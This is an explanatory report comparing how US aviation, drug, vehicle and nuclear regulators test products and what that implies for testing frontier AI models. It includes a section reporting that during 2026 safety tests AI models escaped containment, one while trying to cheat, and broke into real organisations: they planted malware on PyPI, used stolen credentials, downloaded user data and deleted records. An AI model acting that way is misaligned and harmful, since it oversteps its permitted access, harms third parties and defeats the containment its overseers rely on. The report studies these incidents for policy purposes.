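# How government safety regulators test aircraft, drugs, vehicles and nuclear reactors, and what applies to AI models

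## What safety regulators test and who does the testing

A safety regulator is a state body with the legal power to keep a dangerous product off the market, or to order its maker to repair or withdraw it. Its staff need to know how the product behaves to use that power sensibly, but most of the people who know work for the company that built it. The regulators of aircraft, drugs, vehicles and nuclear reactors have spent decades working out how to get that information and how far to trust it. Governments now face much the same problem with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

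### Five American agencies

A new airliner needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Congressional Research Service describes them in *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019). The type certificate approves the design. The production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can reproduce that design reliably. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly. Most of the engineering debate is over the type certificate, but federal law forbids anyone to fly a civil aircraft without an airworthiness certificate. Strictly, the FAA controls the use of aircraft rather than their sale, but no airline will buy an aircraft it can't legally fly.

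A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved an application containing evidence that the drug is safe and that it works. The applicant, called the sponsor, is usually the company that ran or paid for the trials. The sponsor must also send the FDA its plans before giving an experimental drug to people, and the agency then has 30 days to stop the trial from starting.

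Two agencies regulate cars, but only one approves new models before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, including those for brakes, seat belts and crash protection, and the manufacturer certifies on a label attached to the car that it complies. After cars are sold, NHTSA can order a recall of those that fail a standard or have a safety defect. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates exhaust emissions, and a manufacturer may not sell a new model until the EPA has issued a certificate of conformity. The manufacturer needs a new certificate for every model year.

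The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Traditionally, a power company needs a permit to build a plant and a licence to run it. A newer route combines the two in a single licence, but before the operator loads fuel, the NRC must still find that the finished plant meets the criteria in that licence. The NRC can refuse to allow construction or operation, much as other regulators can stop a sale, and it can order a running plant to shut down.

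Other agencies could have served as comparisons. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched the whole US federal government for agencies worth studying with advanced AI in mind. They scored each agency on criteria including how restrictive its rules are, how many of its staff hold doctorates and how heavily it fines large companies. The EPA scored highest. The NRC, FDA, FAA and several financial regulators were also in the top 5 percent, while NHTSA is absent from the table of top scorers. Much of the scoring relies on word counts from the federal rulebook, and the EPA's score covers all of its work, of which car exhaust is a small part. The ranking is a fair reason to look at these agencies, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

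### Who produces the evidence, who checks it and who decides

Whether the government tests a product involves three questions: who produces the evidence about it, who checks that evidence, and who decides whether the product may go on sale or into use. Producing the evidence can mean running a trial, crashing a car or calculating what happens when a pump fails. The three answers can differ within a single industry, and a good deal of confusion about regulation comes from mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another.

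| Product and agency | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Who decides, and when | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (FAA) | The manufacturer, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests | FAA engineers and test pilots, with designees who often work for the manufacturer | The FAA or its designees, before the aircraft enters service | Premarket approval |
| Drugs (FDA) | The sponsor, through laboratory studies and clinical trials | FDA reviewers and inspectors | The FDA, before sale | Premarket approval |
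| Reactors (NRC) | The applicant, mostly through calculation backed by experiment | NRC reviewers and inspectors | The NRC, before construction and before operation | Premarket approval |
| Vehicle emissions (EPA) | The manufacturer, usually in its own laboratory | EPA staff, who review applications and retest some vehicles | The EPA, before sale, every model year | Premarket approval |
| Vehicle safety (NHTSA) | The manufacturer, by methods it chooses | NHTSA, on a sample of vehicles already on sale | The manufacturer, before sale; NHTSA can order a recall later | Self-certification |

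Under premarket approval, no one may sell a product until a state body has judged evidence of its safety. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the state checks samples after sale. The difference matters in practice when the regulator is slow, short of staff or unsure. Premarket approval keeps the product off the market until the regulator decides, which costs the company money and may deprive patients of a useful drug. With self-certification, sales continue in the meantime, and the agency has to build a case before it can force a recall. Neither system determines how much testing is done or how good it is. A careful manufacturer may test far beyond what NHTSA's standards require, and an approving agency may accept a product on little evidence.

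The state does not do most of the testing in any of the four industries. The FAA's staffing makes this almost certain for aircraft. In 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 employees and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. Its largest certification office, in Seattle, dealt mainly with Boeing and had about 40 people. The manufacturer must show by its own tests and analysis that the design complies. FAA pilots then fly the aircraft themselves, but they check only a sample of what the company has already tested.

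The division between company and regulator is even sharper for drugs. The sponsor recruits the patients, pays the hospitals, collects the results and submits them, and the FDA's reviewers work from that submission. Applicants to the NRC have to use computer models to show what would happen in accidents that nobody can stage at full scale. They test the models against smaller experiments, and the NRC reviews the models and the results. When the plant is built, the company carries out the tests that its licence requires, while NRC inspectors watch some of them and review the records.

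Cars do not have to pass a government crash test before they go on sale, although crash tests are what most people picture when they think of government testing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that ran on ABC News, gives NHTSA as its example of a government deciding what is safe, because the agency puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. That description is accurate, but NHTSA buys cars that are already in showrooms and crashes a selection of them, partly to check compliance and partly to give buyers a star rating. Its standards describe the test it will apply if it picks a model, and the manufacturer need not have run the same test. A company that uses reasonable care may certify a model based on simulation or other engineering evidence.

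That example also involves writing the test, a job the three questions don't emphasize. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing in nine industries, divides any audit into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. A regulator that runs few tests can still strongly influence what counts as passing by helping to develop them. NHTSA and the EPA develop much of the test themselves. They specify the barrier, the dummy, or the speed at which a car must run on the rollers, and companies produce the results. No single trial design would suit both an antibiotic and a cancer drug, so the FDA has the sponsor propose the trial and then comments on it.

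Stein and colleagues place aviation among the industries where public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. Whether that is right depends on whether the FAA's designees, the private people and organisations that make findings on its behalf, count as part of the agency. Their findings are legally the agency's, but manufacturers pay many of them, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies have long done most of the work behind airworthiness certificates.

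Governments leave much of the testing to companies partly because a large drug trial or flight-test programme would use up an agency's budget. The other reason, which is harder to remove, is that testing is part of designing. Engineers who find that a wing vibrates at high speed will stiffen it and fly it again, perhaps many times. An agency that ran those tests would be doing much of the development, and would then have to judge a design it had helped to shape.

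### Four ways of checking

If the company produces the evidence, the regulator's independence rests mostly on how it checks, and the four main methods catch different faults.

A regulator can delegate checks to a designee. The FAA relies on delegation more than the other agencies here. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a unit inside a company carries out certification tasks for the government. Delegation gives the agency more capacity and expertise, since the designee knows the product and works on site. However, it does not make the checks more independent of the company, and the agency still has to find out whether its designees are doing the job properly.

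Reanalysis is the regulator's own calculation from data that the company collected. It is most common in drug review. Suppose a sponsor gives a drug to 200 patients and an inert placebo to another 200. On the drug, 40 people drop out and 96 of the remaining 160 recover, which is 60 percent. On the placebo, 20 drop out and 90 of the remaining 180 recover, which is 50 percent. The sponsor's summary table reports a ten-point advantage. A reviewer who has patient-level data, meaning the record of each participant, can instead count everyone who dropped out as a failure. The recovery rates are then 48 percent on the drug (96 of 200) and 45 percent on the placebo (90 of 200). Without testing any new patients, the reviewer has found that most of the advantage depended on leaving out the people who quit, some of whom may have quit because the drug made them ill. But reanalysis uses only what the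 company recorded, so if somebody invented patients, the new calculation will include them.

A confirmatory test is one that the regulator runs or commissions to check a result the company has reported. The EPA, for example, can call in a car and measure its exhaust at the agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Such a test can expose a false or careless measurement, which recalculating the company's results would not reliably do. It costs more than recalculation, so agencies check only some results this way. It also has the same weaknesses as the test procedure it repeats, so a car that runs cleanly on laboratory rollers but not on the road will pass the agency's test as it did the company's.

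Inspection means visiting the place where the evidence or the product comes from. FDA inspectors visit clinics to compare patients' medical files with what the sponsor submitted, and they visit the factories that will make the drug. The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating power plants. Inspectors check whether the trial, the weld or the maintenance happened as the paperwork describes, so they can find invented patients that reanalyzing the submitted data would miss. They may never measure the product's safety directly.

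### Government AI institutes

Governments have set up AI institutes to test frontier models without first deciding what the institutes may do with the results. These institutes, which have developed since 2023, also work on testing methods, but they generally have no authority to approve or forbid a model's release. Britain founded its institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by late October 2026 had been renamed again (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*,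 2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its tasks, according to the NIST page of that title, include making "voluntary agreements" with developers and testing for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

Unlike the FAA and the FDA, which decide a great deal but run few tests, these institutes run tests themselves but decide very little. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models were able to do. This is closer access than a confirmatory test of a finished product would give, but it depends on the developer's agreement.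 ABC News put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular models perform. The centre still issues guidance on method, and in early December NIST was inviting comments on its draft practices for measuring how much a model helps a person carry out a task.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee has complained about the AI Security Institute's lack of legal power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. The government had already tabled a clause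 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world the companies are.

The American position in December 2026 is harder to describe because practice may no longer match the formal rules, under which the arrangement is voluntary. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August, but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The MONITOR Act, one of three bills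 now before Congress, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as in effect writing down what the administration already does. If that is right, American AI companies already work under something like premarket approval, although no statute requires it.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing. MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act would leave it to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government would then do more of the testing itself than the FAA, FDA, EPA, NHTSA or NRC ever has. Congress has passed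 none of the three bills, and most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

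## Disasters and the duty to test before sale

AI bills are now waiting in Congress, as earlier safety bills did. The bill that gave the FDA its power over new drugs took five years to pass, and for most of that time it did not require companies to test a drug before selling it. Congress added that requirement after a company poisoned more than 100 people.

### Drugs in 1938 and 1962

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could legally sell a lethal medicine if the label was honest and the drug had the stated strength. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee was selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a tablet and a powder, and a salesman reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's chief chemist found the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally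 used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody at the company had tested it on animals or checked the medical journals, which had already reported that the solvent damaged kidneys. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

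The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. An elixir is supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they and other officials recovered 234 of the 240 gallons, the rest of which patients had drunk.

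President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. It required the maker of a new drug to file an application with reports of safety tests, a full list of ingredients, a description of the manufacturing process and the proposed label. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. The maker did not have to show that the drug worked. The FDA's history, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, describes this system as premarket approval, but a drug could go on sale without explicit approval. According to Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, an application took effect after 60 days unless the government refused it or extended the period, which it could do up to 180 days.

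In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide. The sedative was already on sale in dozens of countries, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Javorsky recounts in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that Kelsey knew of reports of nerve damage in long-term users and thought the company's evidence of safety inadequate. She kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day review period. Javorsky loosely describes this as rejecting the drug. The company's representatives visited her dozens of times to complain. By the end of 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, including missing arms and legs, which affected at least 10,000 children. The company withdrew its American application in March 1962.

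That October, Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962). Companies could no longer sell a new drug just because the government had not objected; the government had to approve it first. The FDA had 180 days to approve a drug or offer the applicant a hearing. It had to reject any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of its claimed effect, which the statute defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including studies in patients. The government could now require sponsors to submit the results of animal tests before they tested a drug in people. Doctors running trials had to get their patients' consent, unless they judged this impracticable or against the patient's interests.

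### Aircraft and cars

On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to watch for other aircraft themselves. In the spring of 1958 two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed another 61 people. The Federal Aviation Act, which President Eisenhower signed that August, created the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration. The act gave the agency control of the airspace used by both civil and military aircraft, and transferred to it an older board's power to write safety rules.

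The Act also made the new agency responsible for certifying aircraft designs, but the government had been doing this since 1927, under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Crashes were common in the 1920s, and aviation companies themselves had pressed for federal rules because they expected few people to fly without such rules. The Grand Canyon collision therefore explains which agency certifies American aircraft today, but does little to explain why the government requires certification.

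By the mid-1960s, road crashes were killing around 50,000 Americans a year, mostly one or two at a time rather than in large disasters. The lawyer Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that manufacturers were selling cars they could have made much safer. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September, President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the government to write performance standards for new vehicles and made it illegal to sell a vehicle that failed them. Manufacturers had to certify that each vehicle complied and notify owners of safety defects, but Congress did not require them to repair those defects free of charge until 1974.

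This is self-certification. For exhaust emissions, Congress instead required government approval before sale, in the Clean Air Act of 1970. One reason for the difference may have been that a laboratory can measure exhaust on a running prototype, while testing against many safety standards means wrecking the car. Requiring approval for safety would also have meant that a federal agency had to approve manufacturers' new models every autumn, when it did not yet have any staff or standards.

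### Whether disasters have to come first

According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), scholars commonly say that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In the usual account, the public learns from a dramatic event what harm an unregulated market can do, and the outcry pushes politicians to act. Carpenter and Sin describe this as a rival to capture theory, which holds that regulation mainly serves the industry it covers. The Air Commerce Act fits the tragedy account poorly, because the aviation industry had wanted it.

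The claim is also rather easy to support. Carpenter and Sin list events that scholars count, including Nader's report, a novel about meatpacking, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal and the slow spread of thalidomide injuries. With a list that broad, anyone who looks back from a statute will nearly always find a tragedy. A fairer test would be to look for mandates with no prior disaster and disasters that produced no mandate.

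Congress required nuclear reactors to be licensed before there had been any disaster at an American nuclear power station. It passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale station began producing electricity and 25 years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Under the Act, a company needed a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission before it could build or run a reactor. Fear of harm played a part, because Hiroshima had shown what nuclear energy could do. But a premarket test is also much easier to impose on an activity that is already banned, and the law had kept reactors in government hands since 1946. The 1954 licences let private companies in, so Congress did not have to take a freedom away from an existing industry.

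The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 led to changes in an existing regulatory system. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Until then, reviewers had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The NRC then required better operator training, clearer control rooms and plans for evacuating people nearby. Similarly, the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 led Congress to tighten aircraft certification, which had long been compulsory.

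Other disasters produced no mandate. While the FDA was collecting the elixir, its head, Walter Campbell, reminded the public of dinitrophenol, a drug that had been killing and blinding people for years and still was. The agency had also put together an exhibition of such products, which a journalist called the Chamber of Horrors. It included a radium tonic that killed its users and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. All of these products were legal, and Congress had not changed the law.

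A disaster makes it much easier to impose a test on an industry that is already selling its product freely, especially if a bill is ready. But not all testing mandates have followed disasters.

### Why some laws fit the disaster and others don't

Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the original bill, wrote a history of the 1938 Act five months after it passed. In 1933 he and his colleagues had to improve the existing law while keeping its basic arrangement, under which the FDA acted only after an offence. Cavers thought that a workable licensing system would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would never have passed one. He also thought that the elixir deaths could well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier drafts. Those drafts would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the drug, but would not have required anyone to test it before sale.

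After the elixir deaths, Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, introduced a separate measure on new drugs. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and Congress put a fuller House version into the main bill. The deaths had helped only this clause on untested drugs, and the rest of the bill still met opposition. Months after the poisonings, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, a change Cavers considered his side's main defeat. Apple growers, worried about limits on insecticide residues, were still fighting over how far courts could overrule the regulations.

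The FDA's history says that a public outcry drove the bill through Congress. This part of the story is less certain. Newspapers and radio stations did warn people about the elixir, and a bereaved mother wrote to Roosevelt asking for a change in the law. But Cavers found that the press had almost ignored the bill itself. *The New York Times* had put it on the front page once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to ask what had happened to it. Both accounts can be true if the deaths mainly influenced legislators, who did not want to be seen defending untested medicines.

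Somebody also has to explain what the disaster means. Campbell called the misbranding charge "technical and trivial" and used the case to argue for a stronger law. Reason Foundation, reviewing a later book by Carpenter on the FDA, says Carpenter documents how FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. In 1937 the explanation was unusually simple. A few animal tests would have exposed the poison, so requiring safety tests directly addressed the failure.

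The 1962 drug law was less closely tied to its disaster, since most of the bill predated the thalidomide scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver had started by investigating drug prices, and he complained that companies charged a great deal for medicines that might not work. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of efficacy would not have kept it off the market, and Kelsey had already done that under the 1938 Act. The clauses on experimental drugs came closer to addressing the actual gap, because the company had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials while its application was pending. A law can still be good even if it leaves open the gap that a disaster exposed. The efficacy rule had the least to do with thalidomide, yet it became the basis of modern drug trials.

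### AI models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies admitted that their models had hacked outside organisations during safety tests. Before release, developers often test a model's hacking ability with a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it must break into a target computer and retrieve hidden information. They switch off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and usually intend to keep the exercise offline. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was the first to report a breach, in which two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat. In that case a model got online by finding a previously unknown software flaw, whereas at Anthropic and Meta configuration errors had left the connection open, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

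Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had broken into systems at three organisations. All three break-ins happened during exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident. The worst involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

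In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and gave it stronger signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic revised its explanation, calling the conduct misaligned and admitting that its pre-release checks had given no warning of a problem this severe. It has also given METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation.

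Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unnamed organisation, again during an Irregular test, and promised a full account later. Google did not publicly confirm until 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target in this Irregular exercise had the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Irregular says it told the companies concerned in late July. Willison (2026), commenting on the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of the break-ins, wrote that Google had known about them since then and disclosed them only when the newspaper asked.

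Google's reasons were that Gemini had done no damage and had stopped as soon as it recognised a real company. Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). That may be right, but a model that stops once may not stop the next time. One of Anthropic's experimental models also stopped its attack when it realised where it was, but in most of the reruns it continued.

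On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits of advanced models. Some advocates had expected events of this kind. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who compared the FDA's past crises with those that dangerous algorithms might cause and hoped to avoid "repeating that history".

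These disasters are mild compared with the one in 1937. Nobody is known to have died, and the companies have reported only a few victims. But thalidomide did most of its harm abroad and still led Congress to pass a stalled bill. If Congress wants to act now, it could pass one of the three AI bills.

A duty to test before sale would not have prevented these break-ins, because the companies were already testing before sale and the tests caused the harm. Requiring more tests with the safeguards off would create more chances for the same accident. The closest precedent in drug law is the part of the 1962 amendments on experimental medicines, under which the state controls how a company runs its trials as well as what it may sell. Drug sponsors must report serious side effects to the FDA while a trial is still running, but Google had no comparable duty to tell the public in July.

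A letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), dated 7 August, addressed the problem more directly than the general demand for standards. The senator called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure, and asked Meta who had monitored the test, why internet access was open and whether the company had told any federal agency. Those rules would have to bind government testers too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

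## Delegating certification to manufacturers' employees

Most of the people who check a new Boeing airliner for the FAA are designees who work for Boeing. This kind of delegation is easy to confuse with three other ways of checking a product.

| Arrangement | Who employs the person checking | On whose behalf that person acts | What the state can do about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation (Boeing's certification unit) | The manufacturer | The FAA | Reverse the finding or withdraw the authority |
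| Self-certification (car safety) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Test cars already on sale and order a recall |
| Outside audit (the auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire) | An auditing firm, which the company pays | The auditing firm | Nothing, unless a law gives the audit some effect |
| Resident inspection (nuclear plants) | The government | The government | Act on the finding directly |

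A designee at Boeing and a test engineer at a carmaker may do much the same work, but the FAA has far more control over the designee. According to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), the FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time for any appropriate reason, and can reopen a designee's finding on its own initiative. The FAA also regards designees as legally distinct from their employers while they do its work, which is awkward for them because their employers still set their salaries and decide on their promotions.

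### From individual engineers to company units

American aviation agencies have had people outside government help examine and test aircraft since the 1920s. In the 1940s the government began appointing designated engineering representatives, many of them manufacturers' employees, who could approve particular items. The FAA kept this system when it took over in 1958.

The larger change came in 2005, when the FAA created the ODA programme on the advice of a committee that had consulted the industry. Under the programme, each company chose and managed the members of its own certification unit. Elias reports that 13 manufacturers could carry out type certification work on their own products by March 2021. Boeing could also do the work for production certificates and issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft.

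Congress generally wanted more delegation. A 2018 law required the FAA to set targets for speeding up certification, partly by making full use of its designees. In 2015 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, had already found that the agency had no adequate way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee ODA units. Employee unions had also said the FAA lacked the resources to expand the programme.

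The FAA argues that delegation lets designees handle routine, well-understood tasks while its own engineers concentrate on whatever is new or critical to safety. This is sensible for an agency with few engineers if it can tell which systems are new or critical, but it relies largely on the manufacturer for that information.

### How one system gets its approval

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add new flight-control software to an existing aircraft model. It applies for an amended type certificate, for which the FAA will examine only the changes and whatever they affect. The company then writes certification plans, each covering one part of the project. In each plan, it lists the applicable rules and explains how it will show that it meets them, whether by test, calculation or inspection.

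The FAA decides which plans to keep for its own engineers and which to delegate to the company's ODA unit. For the 737 MAX, Boeing and the agency agreed on 93 plans. According to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), which reviewed the FAA's aircraft certification process, the FAA initially judged 35 of them, or 38 percent, suitable for delegation and kept the other 58. Information Boeing gave the agency early in the project strongly influenced that division.

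Next, the company's engineers write a safety assessment describing what would happen if the system failed. The worse the outcome, the rarer the failure must be. Under the FAA's rules, a catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, must be extremely improbable, which the agency takes to mean about one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A system whose failure the engineers classify as catastrophic therefore can't depend on one sensor, though one may be enough if they choose a milder category.

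The company has to show that the system complies, and the FAA has to find that it does. An FAA engineer reviews the evidence and makes the finding for plans the agency has kept, while a member of the ODA unit signs on the FAA's behalf for delegated plans. The ODA member may be well acquainted with the engineers who wrote the safety assessment, and may even have helped settle the design. The Inspector General later asked the FAA to examine this overlap. Once all the findings are in, the FAA issues the amended type certificate.

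### What happened to MCAS

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds, then pushed it down again if the sensor still showed too steep an angle.

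Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed and to move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, two months after the MAX first flew, the programme's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed, within the range of normal flight, and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A false sensor reading shortly after take-off could then trigger a movement about four times as large as the original limit.

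The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the minutes of a June 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, emphasising that MCAS was new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing designee agreed with the plan.

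Within hours of the MCAS redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove mention of the system from the pilots' operating manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA's test pilots knew about the stronger version that summer, and that Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to other staff while playing down its significance. But key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need told the Inspector General that they hadn't known, according to AINonline (2020).

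The FAA had originally reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Elias dates the delegation of the flight-control computer, including the logic of MCAS, to September 2016. That was six months after Boeing had strengthened the system, and Boeing did not send the FAA its formal safety assessments of MCAS until that November and the following January. FAA managers told the Inspector General that manufacturers often submit these assessments near the end of the process. If so, the agency was routinely deciding what to delegate before it had the best evidence about what was dangerous.

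The assessments did not treat a failure of MCAS as catastrophic, so Boeing's engineers could use a single sensor. The assessments relied on pilots recognising and correcting the problem, and federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to deal with an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. Four Boeing designees knew about the test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, although no rule required Boeing to share the result.

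The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane dived into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after several foreign regulators had done so.

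### Pressure inside the unit

About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in or for the unit that acted on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, or about one for every 60 of these Boeing employees. The FAA engineers also had their own certification work, and Gates reports that the Inspector General described a culture in that office "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules".

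In 2016, at the height of work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed its designees after the FAA had found evidence that managers were putting undue pressure on them. Of those who replied, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Perceived pressure doesn't prove that anybody signed a bad finding. The survey could also overstate the pressure if people with a complaint were more likely to respond, or understate it if employees who feared consequences kept quiet.

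Seven of Boeing's own audits in 2018 and 2019 found no violation of the FAA's rules on undue pressure, although one recorded that unit members lacked confidence in the process for reporting it. But the FAA began formal action against the company in November 2018, citing five cases of alleged interference, conflicting duties or pressure. The Inspector General also described cases in which managers had pushed designees to find that something complied without giving them enough time to review it.

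Some designees had seen the danger in MCAS. In 2015 one of them asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a designee raised concerns about how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly and how faulty sensor data would affect it. Both crashes involved these faults. Delegation had put people with detailed knowledge of the product in a position to check it, as its supporters say it does. But the House committee found that Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns and that the designee did not pass them on to the FAA.

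### Delegation, concealment or weak review

Two official inquiries disagreed about delegation. Democratic staff of the House committee investigated for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. They concluded that excessive delegation to Boeing had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee the company, and that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. The Special Committee, which Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao appointed in 2019, called delegation an appropriate and effective tool. It wanted the FAA to keep the system but make ODA units completely independent when they acted for the agency.

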